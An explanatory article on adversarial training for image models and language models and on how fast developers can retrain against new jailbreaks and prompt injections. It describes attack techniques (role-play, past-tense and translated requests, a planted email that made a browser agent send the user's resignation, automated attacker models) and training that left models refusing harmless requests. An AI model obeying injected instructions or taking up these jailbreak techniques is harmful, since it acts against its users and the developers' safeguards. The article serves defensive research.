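# Adversarial training against evolving attacks: why it lags, and how parallel training shortens the response

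## Adversarial training and the attacks it answers

Adversarial training is a way to make a machine-learning model resistant to deliberate attempts to make it fail. A developer generates attacks against the model, trains it to behave correctly under them, and keeps generating new ones as the model changes. Researchers developed the method on image classifiers, which assign labels to pictures. Developers now also use it on large language models and on agents, which are language models that act through tools such as a browser or an email account. The method lags behind new kinds of attack because a developer cannot train on one until someone finds it, and the attack keeps working until the developer releases the retrained model.

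Adversarial training changes the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, while other defences leave them unchanged. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025) describes Google DeepMind's strategy, which includes making models refuse harmful requests even under attack, and adding monitoring and limits on who may use a dangerous model in case the refusals fail.

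### Adversarial examples, jailbreaks and prompt injections

An adversarial example is an input altered to make a model get it wrong. In images, the alteration can be too small to see. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, changed the pixels of a photograph by no more than the smallest step an 8-bit image can record, and the classifier GoogLeNet changed its answer. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reprints the picture with its two labels, "panda" before the change and "gibbon" after.

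A jailbreak is an attack by the model's own user, who wants an output that the developer or operator has forbidden. Suppose a book club's chatbot has instructions never to give away the ending of a novel. It refuses a member who asks for the ending outright, but it may give the ending away if the member asks it to play a character who reveals endings. Real jailbreaks are often this simple. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's terminology, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), lists role-play and translation into a less common language among the standard techniques. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026) reports that putting a request into the past tense can also work, even against models with adversarial training.

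In a prompt injection the user is innocent and is often the victim. A third party plants instructions in material that the model will read on the user's behalf, and the model follows them as if the user had given them. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *SecPO*, print a harmless case from their training data. The user asks for a program that finds the prime numbers in a given range. The accompanying data gives the range, 4 to 20, and then continues with a fake system note that demands an anagram of the word "fire". A robust model writes the program; a hijacked one answers "rife". With an agent, the same trick can do damage. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a planted email that made a browser agent send the user's resignation to the chief executive, when the user had asked only for an out-of-office reply. (Vassilev and colleagues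 call this form "indirect", because they also recognise a direct form that the user types in. Chen and colleagues and OpenAI use the plain term for the indirect form.)

### The min-max problem

Attacks of this sort are older than deep learning. Vassilev and colleagues trace adversarial examples against spam filters to 2004, and they credit two groups, working independently in 2013, with an effective way of computing such examples from a model's gradients. Training on the results was at first impractical because each example took a slow search. Goodfellow and colleagues removed that obstacle in 2014 with a much faster attack. Three years later Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, stated the whole procedure as a single optimisation problem, of a kind that statisticians had studied since Abraham Wald's work in the 1930s and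 1940s:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[L_{\text{worst}}(\theta, x, y)\big], \qquad L_{\text{worst}}(\theta, x, y) = \max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$$

- $\theta$ stands for the model's weights.
- $x$ is an input, such as an image, and $y$ is its correct label. $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution from which such pairs come, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it.
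- $\delta$ is the change that the attacker makes, so $x+\delta$ is the attacked input.
- $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of changes that the attacker may make.
- $L$ is the loss, a number that is high when the model does badly on the attacked input and low when it does well. $L_{\text{worst}}$ is the highest loss that any allowed change can cause on a given input.

In the formula, the maximum is the highest loss that any allowed change to an input can cause. The minimum is the lowest average of these worst-case losses, over all inputs, that any choice of weights can achieve. In practice, a computer approximates both by repeated small steps, searching for harmful changes in an inner loop and updating the weights in an outer loop.

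Mądry and colleagues define $\mathcal{S}$ to let the attacker change every pixel, but each by at most a fixed amount $\varepsilon$. For CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, they set $\varepsilon$ to 8 on the usual brightness scale from 0 to 255, so a pixel with the value 120 can become anything from 112 to 128. If the loss is low for every change in $\mathcal{S}$, no allowed attack can fool the model, but this guarantee doesn't cover changes outside $\mathcal{S}$. It also requires finding the maximum loss over $\mathcal{S}$, which nobody can compute exactly for a deep network. The developer therefore trains on the worst input the search finds, and a weak search makes a model look safer than it is.

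### One training step on images

A step begins with a batch of labelled training images and the current weights, which stay fixed during the inner loop. The computer computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which measures how the loss would change if each pixel became slightly brighter or darker. Ordinary training uses the gradient with respect to the weights instead.

The simplest inner loop uses this information once. Goodfellow and colleagues named it the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM:

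$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

The attack shifts every pixel by the full $\varepsilon$, up or down, whichever raises the loss. Goodfellow and colleagues explained why such small shifts do so much harm. In a linear model with $n$ inputs and weights of average magnitude $m$, the effects of the shifts add up, changing the output by $\varepsilon m n$. An image has thousands of pixels, so the total change in output can be large even when each shift is too small to see. They argued that neural networks behave linearly enough to have the same weakness.

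FGSM's authors built it for speed, and it need not find the worst change. A single straight step works well only where the loss rises in a nearly straight line. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes several shorter steps and recomputes the gradient before each one:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y))\big)$$

Here $t$ counts the steps, $\alpha$ is the step size, and $\Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}$ is the projection, which moves any pixel outside the allowed range back to its edge. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues started from a random point in the allowed range and took 7 steps of size 2. A pixel could travel up to 14 units, but the projection kept it within 8 of its original value.

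The outer loop then trains the model on the attacked images, which replace the originals but keep the correct labels, so the altered panda is still labeled a panda. The computer calculates the loss on these images, takes the gradient with respect to the weights this time, and moves the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss. For the next batch, the inner loop has to search for attacks again using the new weights. This repeated search accounts for most of the method's computation.

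Danskin's theorem shows that lowering the loss on one batch of attacked images makes progress on the min-max problem as a whole, even though the attacks will change in response. The theorem assumes that the loss is smooth and that the inner loop has found a true maximum. Neither condition holds exactly for deep networks, but Mądry and colleagues still saw the loss on attacked images fall steadily throughout training.

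The robustness a network gains depends heavily on the attack used in the inner loop. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network with FGSM on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and its error rate on FGSM examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. But Mądry and colleagues found that, when $\varepsilon$ is large, a network trained this way overfits to the narrow set of images that FGSM produces and has no robustness against PGD.

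Their own PGD-trained network did better. Researchers report such results as robust accuracy, the share of test cases that a model gets right under a given attack. On CIFAR-10, the network's robust accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under PGD with 7 steps and 45.8% under PGD with 20 steps, so a robust accuracy means little unless the attack is specified. Adversarial training also reduced the architecture's accuracy on unaltered images from 95.2% to 87.3%.

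### What changes for text

A language model reads tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. An attacker can change a pixel's value from 120 to 121, but can't make a similarly small change to a token such as "cat". The attacker has to replace tokens or add new ones, so gradient steps can't lead smoothly from one suffix to the next. The possibilities also multiply quickly, and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{100}$ different suffixes of 20 tokens.

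The aim of the training changes too. An image classifier should give the same label before and after the attack. For a language model under a jailbreak, as Hu and colleagues put it, what counts is whether the output is safe, whichever prompt produced it. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, write the outer problem accordingly:

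$$\min_{\theta}\; -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y,\hat{y})\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\log f_\theta(y \mid x+\delta) - \log f_\theta(\hat{y} \mid x+\delta)\big]$$

In this version, $x$ is a harmful request, $y$ a safe answer and $\hat{y}$ a harmful one, and $f_\theta(y \mid x+\delta)$ is the probability that the model gives answer $y$ to the attacked request. The inner loop searches for the $\delta$ that makes the harmful answer most likely. The outer loop trains the model to make the safe answer more likely and the harmful one less likely. Developers usually add a term that rewards good answers to ordinary requests, because otherwise a model can score well on the objective by refusing everything.

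Because text is discrete, one way to find $\delta$ is to search through candidates. Some methods use gradients to suggest which tokens to swap. Chen and colleagues instead use language models to search. For each training example, an attacker model proposes 8 injections, the model under training responds to each, and a judge model scores from 1 to 10 how closely each response followed the injection. The best candidate goes into the next round, with the judge's comments as feedback. After 30 rounds, or 240 attempts, the outer loop trains the model on the best injection. The target response is what the undefended model would have said without the injection.

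Chen and colleagues compared the new model with Meta-SecAlign, an earlier defence trained on fixed attack templates. Both were tested on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model against three attack methods not used to train either defence. On average, the attacks succeeded 89.6% of the time against Meta-SecAlign and 10.5% of the time against the new model. Part of the gain came from a change to the loss function, but generating attacks during training also helped when the loss function stayed the same.

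Another option is to perturb the embeddings, the lists of numbers into which a language model first converts its tokens. Because these numbers can change by small amounts, the inner loop can run much as it does on images, with a limit of $\varepsilon$ on how far each embedding may move. The resulting input corresponds to no actual words, yet Xhonneux and colleagues found that training on such perturbations made models more resistant to jailbreaks in real text, using a small fraction of the compute. In *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, Fu and Wang (2026) later proved a result that helps explain this, though only for a simplified model on regression tasks. The method may not suit every threat, since Chen and colleagues did not find it effective against prompt injection.

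Developers can also train a second model to do the attacking. OpenAI did this for its browser agent using reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and training reinforces whatever earned a reward. The attacker model proposes an injection, a simulator plays out how the agent would respond, and the attacker revises its proposal several times before committing to one. Reinforcement learning suits this problem because the harm may come only after dozens of actions by the agent, with no gradient to follow through them. OpenAI then trained the agent on the attacks that had worked and released the new version to all users. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) describes alternating between training the attacker and the defender every few steps.

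### Attack, attack type and attacker

People use "attack" for several different things, so discussions of a "new attack" easily cause confusion. Strictly, an attack is one input, such as a particular altered panda image or the email that produced the resignation. An attack type is a family of inputs. For images, the set $\mathcal{S}$ defines the family exactly, for instance as all images whose pixels differ from the original by at most 8. For text, the boundaries are looser, and researchers mostly describe families in words, such as role-play jailbreaks or meaningless suffixes. An attacker is whatever produces the attacks, such as FGSM, PGD with 7 steps, the search that Chen and colleagues ran, OpenAI's trained model or a person at a keyboard.

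Attackers of very different strength can use the same type of attack. FGSM and PGD draw on the same set of allowed images, yet a network can resist one and fail against the other. One attacker can also produce several types of attack. OpenAI reports that its attacker model produced strategies that had not appeared in its human testing or in outside reports. A defender who blocks one email has therefore stopped one attack, but may still be vulnerable to other attacks of that type and from that attacker. This is why some developers train one model against a set of attackers.

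The attacker's strength matters just as much for the usual measure on language models, the attack success rate, which is the share of attack attempts that make the model fail. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) describes a test that uses this measure, in which a trained attacker wrote 8 suffixes for each of 108 examples, making 864 attempts. Chen and colleagues instead give the attacker up to 800 attempts at each example and record a success if any one of them works. An attacker that succeeds once in every 8 attempts on every example scores 12.5% by the first method and 100% by the second.

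The same model can resist a smaller share of attacks from the same attacker when the attacker gets more attempts. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), the most robust model resisted 87% of prompt injections when the attacker could query it 150 times and 66% when the attacker had its full budget.

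## From a new attack to a trained fix: the steps and the time they take

The harm a new attack does depends on both its success rate, which describes one model at one moment, and how long it keeps working. To stop it by training, someone has to notice the attack, reproduce it, turn it into a large set of training cases, train the model on them, test the new version and release it. The response time runs from the first use or discovery of the attack to that release. More computing power greatly shortens some of these steps but has almost no effect on others.

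### What each day of delay costs

Suppose attackers try a new prompt injection 1,000 times a day. 40% of the attempts succeed against the current model, and 4% will succeed against the retrained model. If the defender releases the retrained model at the end of day 30, the attackers will have succeeded 400 times a day for 30 days, or 12,000 times. If the defender releases it at the end of day 10, they will have succeeded 4,000 times by then and will succeed 40 times a day for the next 20 days, for a total of 4,800.

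The general formula for the number of successes $S$ is

$$S = N\,\big[\,p_0 R + p_1 (H-R)\,\big]$$

where $N$ is the number of attempts a day, $p_0$ and $p_1$ are the success rates before and after the fix, $R$ is the response time in days and $H$ is the length of the whole period. Each day of delay adds $N(p_0-p_1)$ successes, which is 360 here.

The formula can also compare a faster fix with a better one. If the defender still releases on day 10 but the new model lets through only 2% of attempts, the lower rate prevents another 400 successes, about as many as releasing the original fix one day earlier would. Even an instant fix at 4% leaves 1,200 successes over the 30 days.

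These calculations assume that attackers keep a steady pace and never change their method. In practice, attempts may jump once somebody publishes the attack, and an attacker whose success rate drops to 4% has a strong incentive to look for a variation that works better.

### Finding the attack and reproducing it

A new attack can work for weeks before the defender hears of it. *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) describes four ways Google learns of new attacks. Its staff attack the products by hand, automated attackers do the same on a larger scale, outside researchers report attacks for a reward, and the company follows public disclosures in blogs, social media and the press. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), which covers protections against the use of its models for chemical, biological, radiological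 and nuclear weapons, describes another source, contractors who look for jailbreaks on forums and black markets.

Searching for attacks by hand is slow. Anthropic invited the public to try to get answers to eight forbidden questions about chemical weapons past an earlier version of its classifiers, which are separate language models that read a conversation and block harmful text. Of the 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, only four managed all eight, and each needed at least 33 hours. More computing power speeds up automated searches, because attacker models can try many ideas at once, but it doesn't help with an attack that an outsider has found and kept secret.

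More computing power also allows closer monitoring of what users send, but the monitors go out of date. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) used ten months of dated conversations with real users and found that detectors did badly on jailbreaks that appeared after their training. The paper proposes retraining detectors continually and checking whether a suspicious prompt gets a model to answer requests already known to be harmful. Because this check tests the prompt's effect, it can catch a jailbreak that looks like nothing seen before.

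Once a report arrives, the defender has to reproduce the attack. At Google, as Gavish describes it, the security teams reproduce each new vulnerability, check whether it duplicates an old one, classify it by technique and impact, and assign it to someone. People do most of this work, and it can be hard to tell whether a weakness matters. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) gives an example from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body that tests AI systems. The centre found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent and at first thought them useless to an attacker because of other protections. Its team got a working attack only after combining the flaws with a prompt injection, and that attack succeeded about half the time. More hardware would let the team rerun such an attack many times, which is useful because a model's responses vary, but somebody still has to work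 out how the flaws can be combined.

### From one attack to many training cases

A single successful attack email is not enough to train on, because the model may learn to resist only that email. Defenders therefore write variations. Google uses a system called Simula to expand each catalogued attack into a larger set, then splits the set between training and checking. Gavish reports that the new workflow has increased synthetic data generation by 75%.

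Anthropic has language models write variations on jailbreaks that people have reported. To measure how well this works, it took about 16,000 prompts from people who had tried to break its classifiers, sorted them by date, and trained a new classifier on variations of the earlier half. With this training, the success rate of attacks from the later half fell from 11% to 0.53%. The later prompts came from the same testing campaign as the earlier ones, so the result is better evidence about small changes to known jailbreaks than about entirely new kinds.

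Writing and testing variations of the attack is the easiest step to speed up with more computing power, because a machine can work on one variation without waiting for the others to finish.

### Training, and why the inner loop is expensive

More computing power also speeds up training, but it can't save more time than training takes. If a response takes 20 days and training accounts for 4 of them, training ten times faster brings the release forward by 3.6 days and leaves the other 16 days unchanged. In the example above, that prevents about 1,300 successful attacks.

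Computation is usually counted in passes. A forward pass runs an input through the network to get an output, and a backward pass works back through the network to get the gradient. An ordinary training update needs one of each, and an attack with $k$ gradient steps adds about $k$ more of each. An update with the 7-step attack that Mądry and colleagues used therefore takes about eight times as much computation as an ordinary one. The steps also have to run in sequence, because each one starts from the image that the last one produced. Extra machines can process more images at the same time, but they can't run the steps for a single image in parallel.

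Searching through actual text takes far more computation. Xhonneux and colleagues counted the passes for R2D2, an earlier method that trains a language model on meaningless suffixes. Each attack took 5 backward passes and 2,565 forward passes, or 513 forward passes for every backward one. The gradient only suggests which tokens might be worth swapping, so the search has to run hundreds of candidate suffixes through the model to find the most harmful one.

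R2D2 is already designed to save computation. The search it borrows takes hundreds of thousands of model evaluations to produce one attack at full strength. R2D2 stops after a few steps and refreshes its attacks only once every several updates, so some of them target an earlier version of the weights.

Finding attacks on agents takes more time and compute, because each try requires a full simulated run. OpenAI reports harmful workflows of tens or even hundreds of steps. Suppose the attacker tries five versions of an email and the simulated agent takes 50 actions each time. Producing one training case then takes 250 actions, each of which requires the model to generate text. The actions within a run also have to happen in order.

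A defender can do part of this work in advance. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) reports that training one attacker model took roughly as much computing power as the reinforcement learning of a production model. OpenAI trained the attacker before the defended model, and the finished attacker can produce new attacks without starting from scratch.

### Cheaper inner loops

The largest saving on text comes from perturbing the embeddings instead of searching through words. Xhonneux and colleagues used ten forward and ten backward passes per attack, about 128 times fewer than R2D2. On a single A100, a processor common in AI work, one update took 3.2 seconds for 64 examples, against 1,567.8 seconds for 256 examples with R2D2. That is about 0.05 and 6.1 seconds per example, a ratio of roughly 120, which is close to the ratio of passes.

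In the direct comparison, training on the attacks that need less compute gave Zephyr a stronger defence against PAIR, an attack in which a language model keeps rewriting a jailbreak until it works. Xhonneux and colleagues tested two versions of Zephyr on only 40 harmful requests. PAIR succeeded on 16 (40%) against the version trained with R2D2 and on 4 (10%) against the version trained on embeddings. The same embedding training worked less well on Phi-3-Mini and Mistral-7B, where PAIR still succeeded often, although a variant with a different loss function stopped every attack they tried on Phi-3-Mini.

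Embedding training made the models somewhat less capable. Zephyr scored slightly lower on standard tests after embedding training than after R2D2, although the R2D2 version refused many more harmless requests. Xhonneux and colleagues also found that allowing larger perturbations made models more robust but less useful, and that some settings produced a robust model with no use at all. Finding a good setting takes several training runs, which reduces the time saved, but a laboratory with enough hardware can do those runs in parallel.

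Both methods had a fault that a faster inner loop would not fix. The R2D2 model refused "Tell me a story" but answered "Could you please tell me a story?", and Xhonneux and colleagues saw the same tendency in their own models. Most of the harmful requests in the training data were phrased as commands, so the models had partly learned to refuse commands, and a politely phrased harmful request could get through.

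A second way to save computation is to take one large attack step instead of the usual ten small ones. This cuts each update from eleven pairs of forward and backward passes to about two. Xhonneux and colleagues tried this on language models and got about the same robustness, with slightly more loss of ability. In Mądry and colleagues' tests on images, one-step training failed against PGD, a multi-step attack, so a developer who uses it should test against attacks with many steps.

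Neither saving is much help yet against prompt injections on agents, where the attacker still needs the long simulated runs.

### Testing and release

The defender has to check that the new version resists the attack and still does its ordinary work. According to Gavish, Google runs simulated attacks on products such as Gmail and Docs with the new defence off and then on, so that any difference in the results comes from the defence. Computers can run thousands of these tests at once, so more hardware shortens this step.

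After a bad result, however, the defender has to return to an earlier step. The classifier described above also flagged more harmless text after Anthropic trained it. On one set of advanced biology questions, its false alarm rate rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. Anthropic believed it could correct this by adding harmless biology to the training data, which would mean another round of training and testing.

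Outside testers also follow a schedule. The UK AI Security Institute spent the summer of 2025 attacking OpenAI's protections against biological misuse. According to OpenAI, the two teams met about once a week as the institute attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and the institute attacked it again.

Releasing a fix can take longer than training and testing it combined. The only known step-by-step breakdown from any laboratory is Anthropic's. Creating a new classifier takes 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it takes one to two hours, but deploying it can take days, so faster chips would barely shorten the total. These figures are for a classifier that runs alongside the main model. Retraining the main model requires more training and far more testing, because it changes the weights that produce every answer.

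### How long whole responses have taken

No laboratory seems to have published the time between a new attack and the release of a language model retrained to resist it. The published times are for other kinds of fixes, or for fixes whose kind isn't specified.

OpenAI fixed the two flaws in ChatGPT Agent within one business day of the report. OpenAI doesn't say that it retrained the model, and it may not have needed to. The attack depended on ordinary software flaws as well as the prompt injection, so fixing those flaws would have stopped it. More than a dozen reports from the UK institute led to product changes, changes in how OpenAI enforced its policies, and extra training for its classifiers.

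Anthropic expects to make simple adjustments to its classifiers in 1 to 10 days, and allows weeks to months for attacks that need a new kind of defence. In May 2025, it forecast that users would be able to find a serious jailbreak in public on at most one day in every five to ten, based partly on how few such jailbreaks its testers had found. If each such jailbreak takes three days to fix, that allows for a new one every 15 to 30 days.

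Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives dates for one such fix. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, and researchers at Amazon found a way past its safeguards. On June 12, after learning of their report, the US government put export controls on the model, and Anthropic suspended it for all users, so attackers could not use it either. The model returned on July 1 with a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also interrupts harmless coding work more often. The 19-day suspension included the government's review, and Anthropic does not say how long the training alone took.

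Some fixes take much longer. CyberScoop reported that the security firm Zenity told the AI company Perplexity in 2025 about flaws in its Comet browser, and that a fix came in February 2026. Willison's *The Summer of Johann* reviews a series of prompt-injection flaws that one security researcher had reported to various companies. In what Willison called an alarming number of cases, the company had not fixed the problem after 90 or 120 days. Delays this long probably have more to do with priorities than with computing power.

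The nearest thing to a published record of how long retraining takes to fix an attack is a pair of success rates. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) reports that an attack disguising planted text as the model's own reasoning succeeded more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 and less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI released several models in between and doesn't say which one first resisted the attack.

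### OpenAI's response loop for Atlas

In December 2025 OpenAI updated the browser agent in ChatGPT Atlas in response to a new class of prompt injections, which it had found with its own attacker model. The update included a retrained model and stronger safeguards around it. OpenAI's account is the fullest public description of a response that ends in adversarial training.

Using an in-house attacker merges several of the early steps. The attacker tests its injections in a simulator, so by the time OpenAI learns of an attack, it has already reproduced it. The attacker can then produce more cases for training. It also sees the agent's reasoning, which OpenAI hides from users, and OpenAI expects this to keep the in-house attacker ahead of outsiders.

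OpenAI prioritizes the attacks that currently succeed when it retrains the agent. Its engineers also study records of successful attacks for weaknesses outside the model, such as in the monitoring or the safety instructions the agent receives with each task. When OpenAI sees an attack technique in real use, it can also have the loop imitate that technique and train on the results.

OpenAI calls this a rapid response loop but gives no dates for the discovery, the start of training or the first release to users, so nobody outside the company can calculate the response time. Speed also matters differently when the defender finds the attack first, because the exposure sum stays at zero unless an outsider finds the same attack before the release. How often that happens is an open question, and OpenAI gives no figure.

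### A formal deadline for recovery

In *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025) aim for continual adaptive robustness, a goal whose definition makes response time a requirement. The definition comes from a 2024 position paper and was written for image classifiers, but nothing in it depends on images.

Let $T(P)$ be the time at which the defender discovers an attack type $P$. The set of attacks known at time $t$ is then

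$$K(t) = \{P : T(P) \le t\}$$

The set only grows. The defender's loss at time $t$ is an average over inputs, and each input counts with whichever known attack does the most damage to it:

$$\mathcal{L}(t) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{P\in K(t)} L\big(\theta_t, P(x), y\big)\Big]$$

Here $\theta_t$ stands for the weights in use at time $t$, and $P(x)$ is the altered input that attack $P$ makes from $x$. A model that resists nine attacks but fails against the tenth does badly on this measure.

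The definition then sets two limits on the loss and a grace period $\Delta t$:

$$\mathcal{L}(t) \le \begin{cases} \delta_{\text{unknown}} & \text{if the defender discovered some attack less than } \Delta t \text{ ago} \\ \delta_{\text{known}} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The limit $\delta_{\text{unknown}}$ is the looser of the two. Its name is slightly confusing, because by then the defender knows the attack but hasn't had time to train on it. The model may do worse for a while after a discovery, but only within this limit, and it must return to its normal standard by the end of the grace period.

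In this example, the grace period is seven days. A defender has known attack A for several months, then discovers attack B on day 20 and attack C on day 40.

| Days | Attacks that count | Limit on the loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 19 | A | $\delta_{\text{known}}$ |
| 20 to 26 | A and B | $\delta_{\text{unknown}}$ |
| 27 to 39 | A and B | $\delta_{\text{known}}$ |
| 40 to 46 | A, B and C | $\delta_{\text{unknown}}$ |
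| 47 onwards | A, B and C | $\delta_{\text{known}}$ |

The definition counts time from when the defender discovers the attack. If attackers had been using B since day 5, the first 15 days of damage would not count against the defender, although the exposure sum would include them. The definition is also lenient when new attacks are frequent. If a new type appeared every five days, the seven-day grace period would never end, so the stricter limit would never apply.

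Dai and colleagues use the definition to compare strategies. A defender can retrain from scratch on every known attack each time the set grows, but this is slow, so it needs a large $\Delta t$. A defender can instead train one broadly robust model and never update it. This requires no retraining time, but such models resist each attack less well, so $\delta_{\text{known}}$ has to be high. Dai and colleagues favour fine-tuning the existing model on each new attack, as a middle course between the two.

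In their measurements on CIFAR-10, training from scratch against four attack types took 61 hours when the computer tried all four on every image and kept the most harmful, and 13 hours when it picked one type at random for each batch. Fine-tuning an existing model after a new attack was discovered took between 1.6 and 8.5 hours, depending on the attack and the method. These figures cover only training time, for a small network and small images.

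The looser limit may be harder to meet, because it applies from the moment an attack is discovered, before any training on it. One of their models had trained only on attacks that change pixel values, with a cap on the total change. Before fine-tuning, it classified 69.7% of images correctly under those attacks, but only 2.1% under a spatial attack, which moves parts of the picture slightly. Less than three hours of fine-tuning raised accuracy under the spatial attack to 54.5%.

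## Why training on known attacks leaves new ones open

In the CIFAR-10 experiment above, the model was weak to spatial attacks even though Dai and colleagues had already given it adversarial training. Less than three hours of fine-tuning repaired most of that weakness. Gaps like this have three main causes. The training attacks cover only part of what an attacker can do. The model may learn to spot features of those attacks, such as a typical phrase, instead of the more general lesson the developer intended. And the attacker can study the finished model before choosing an attack, while the developer has to choose the training attacks in advance.

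### Attacks outside the training set

Dai and colleagues had trained their model on $\ell_2$ attacks, which limit the length of the total change:

$$\|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}$$

Here $\delta_i$ is the change to the $i$-th colour value. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, three for each of its 32 × 32 pixels. On the 0-to-255 scale, the limit on the length was 127.5. The researchers then tested the model on this type of attack and three others.

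| Attack type | What the attacker changes | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| $\ell_2$ (used in training) | Any colour values, up to a total length of 127.5 | 69.7% |
| Recolouring | The colours of the picture | 44.94% |
| $\ell_\infty$ | Every colour value, each by at most 8 | 28.41% |
| Spatial distortion | The positions of parts of the picture | 2.08% |

The model classified 91.2% of unaltered images correctly, but only 1.2% of images under all four attacks.

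Much of the drop occurs because these attacks can change an image by more than the training allowed. An $\ell_\infty$ attack, the type that Mądry and colleagues used, can shift all 3,072 values by 8. That change has a length of $8\sqrt{3072}$, or about 443, which is more than three times the training limit. A spatial attack that moves a sharp edge by one pixel, which a person would hardly notice, can change a single value from 0 to 255, twice the allowed length. The training therefore included very few images like the ones these attacks produce.

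It is hard to predict which unseen attacks will succeed. Dai and colleagues tested a similar $\ell_2$-trained model on twelve attack types. Its robust accuracy was 70.0% on the type it had trained on, 80.3% on a "glitch" pattern it had never seen, 15.0% on pixelation and 0.8% on spatial distortion. The attacks differ in strength, so a high figure may only mean the attack was weak. The average was 44.3%, but the union accuracy, the share of images the model classified correctly under all twelve attacks, was 0.1%. Adding a term to the loss function narrowed these gaps but did not close them.

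Text has no neat list of attack types, so gaps in coverage are harder to see. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, found a large gap. They rewrote each of 100 harmful requests in the past tense in up to 20 ways and counted the attack as successful if any version got a harmful answer. Against GPT-4o, the success rate rose from 1% for the plain requests to 57% with a single rewrite and 88% with all 20. Against R2D2, the model trained on meaningless suffixes, it rose from 23% to 98%.

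Those models are from 2024, but in 2026 Hu and colleagues still list past-tense and translated requests among the simple ways around adversarially trained models. The evidence on translation is more mixed. Andriushchenko and Flammarion note that ordinary refusal training tends to carry over between languages, and the translation attack Hu and colleagues cite relied on less common languages.

Once somebody noticed the past-tense gap, closing it took little data. Andriushchenko and Flammarion fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 394 past-tense rewrites of 50 harmful requests, each paired with a refusal, and tested it on 50 other requests. When refusals made up 5% of the training data, the attack's success rate fell from 74% to 0%, but the model also refused 22% of harmless requests on sensitive topics, up from 3%. When refusals made up 2%, the model refused only 6% of the harmless requests, but the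 attack still worked on 24% of the harmful ones.

### Two attempts at wider coverage

Hu and colleagues describe the problem as a gap between two averages. A developer minimises the worst-case loss on $n$ training examples:

$$R_{\text{train}}(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L_{\text{worst}}(\theta, x_i, y_i)$$

What matters after release is the same average over everything people might actually write:

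$$R_{\text{real}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim q}\big[L_{\text{worst}}(\theta, x, y)\big]$$

In the second formula, $q$ is the distribution of natural prompts and answers. A better inner loop finds more harmful changes near each training prompt, but it can't make up for prompts missing from the data. A past-tense request is a different sentence and may be far from every training prompt.

Their remedy, distributional adversarial training, starts from harmful answers and works backwards to prompts that might produce them. An ordinary language model is poorly suited to this because it writes from left to right. A diffusion language model can fill in blanks anywhere in a text, so the researchers could supply the answer and have the model fill in the prompt. They generated 1,000 prompts for each harmful behaviour in a standard collection, tried them on the model they wanted to defend, and kept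 the 16 that worked best for each behaviour, 1,600 in total. They then ran the embedding training of Xhonneux and colleagues on these prompts.

The tests used 100 other harmful requests and five kinds of attack. On Llama 3 8B, at least one attack succeeded on 36% of the requests, compared with 88% after embedding training alone. On the larger Qwen2.5 14B, the figures were 18% and 93%.

Nearly all of this improvement came from one attack, in which a diffusion model fills in prompts the same way it did to make the training data. That attack succeeded 32% of the time against the new Llama model and 88% of the time against the one with embedding training alone. The two models were about equally robust to the other four attacks, which succeeded at most 13% of the time. So the method improves robustness to the kind of prompt a diffusion model writes, but its main evaluation did not include the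 past-tense and translated requests that motivated it.

The quality of the generated prompts mattered more than their number. After training on 16 effective prompts for each behaviour, the Llama model resisted 78% of the diffusion attacks. It resisted 46% after training on a single effective prompt, but only 39% after training on the 16 least effective of the 1,000. The embedding step was also necessary, because a model trained only on the generated prompts failed against 88% of attacks that try many random variations of a request.

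Hu and colleagues also prove a bound on the gap. If the worst-case loss is never more than $M$, and the generated prompts differ from natural ones by at most $\varepsilon$ on average (in total variation, a standard distance between distributions), then

$$|R_{\text{real}}(\theta) - R_{\text{generated}}(\theta)| \le 2M\varepsilon$$

If the loss is between 0 and 1 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.05, the two averages can differ by at most 0.1. But nobody can measure $\varepsilon$ for all the harmful prompts people might write. The bound also applies to an average over natural prompts, and a determined attacker will look for a rare prompt that barely affects that average.

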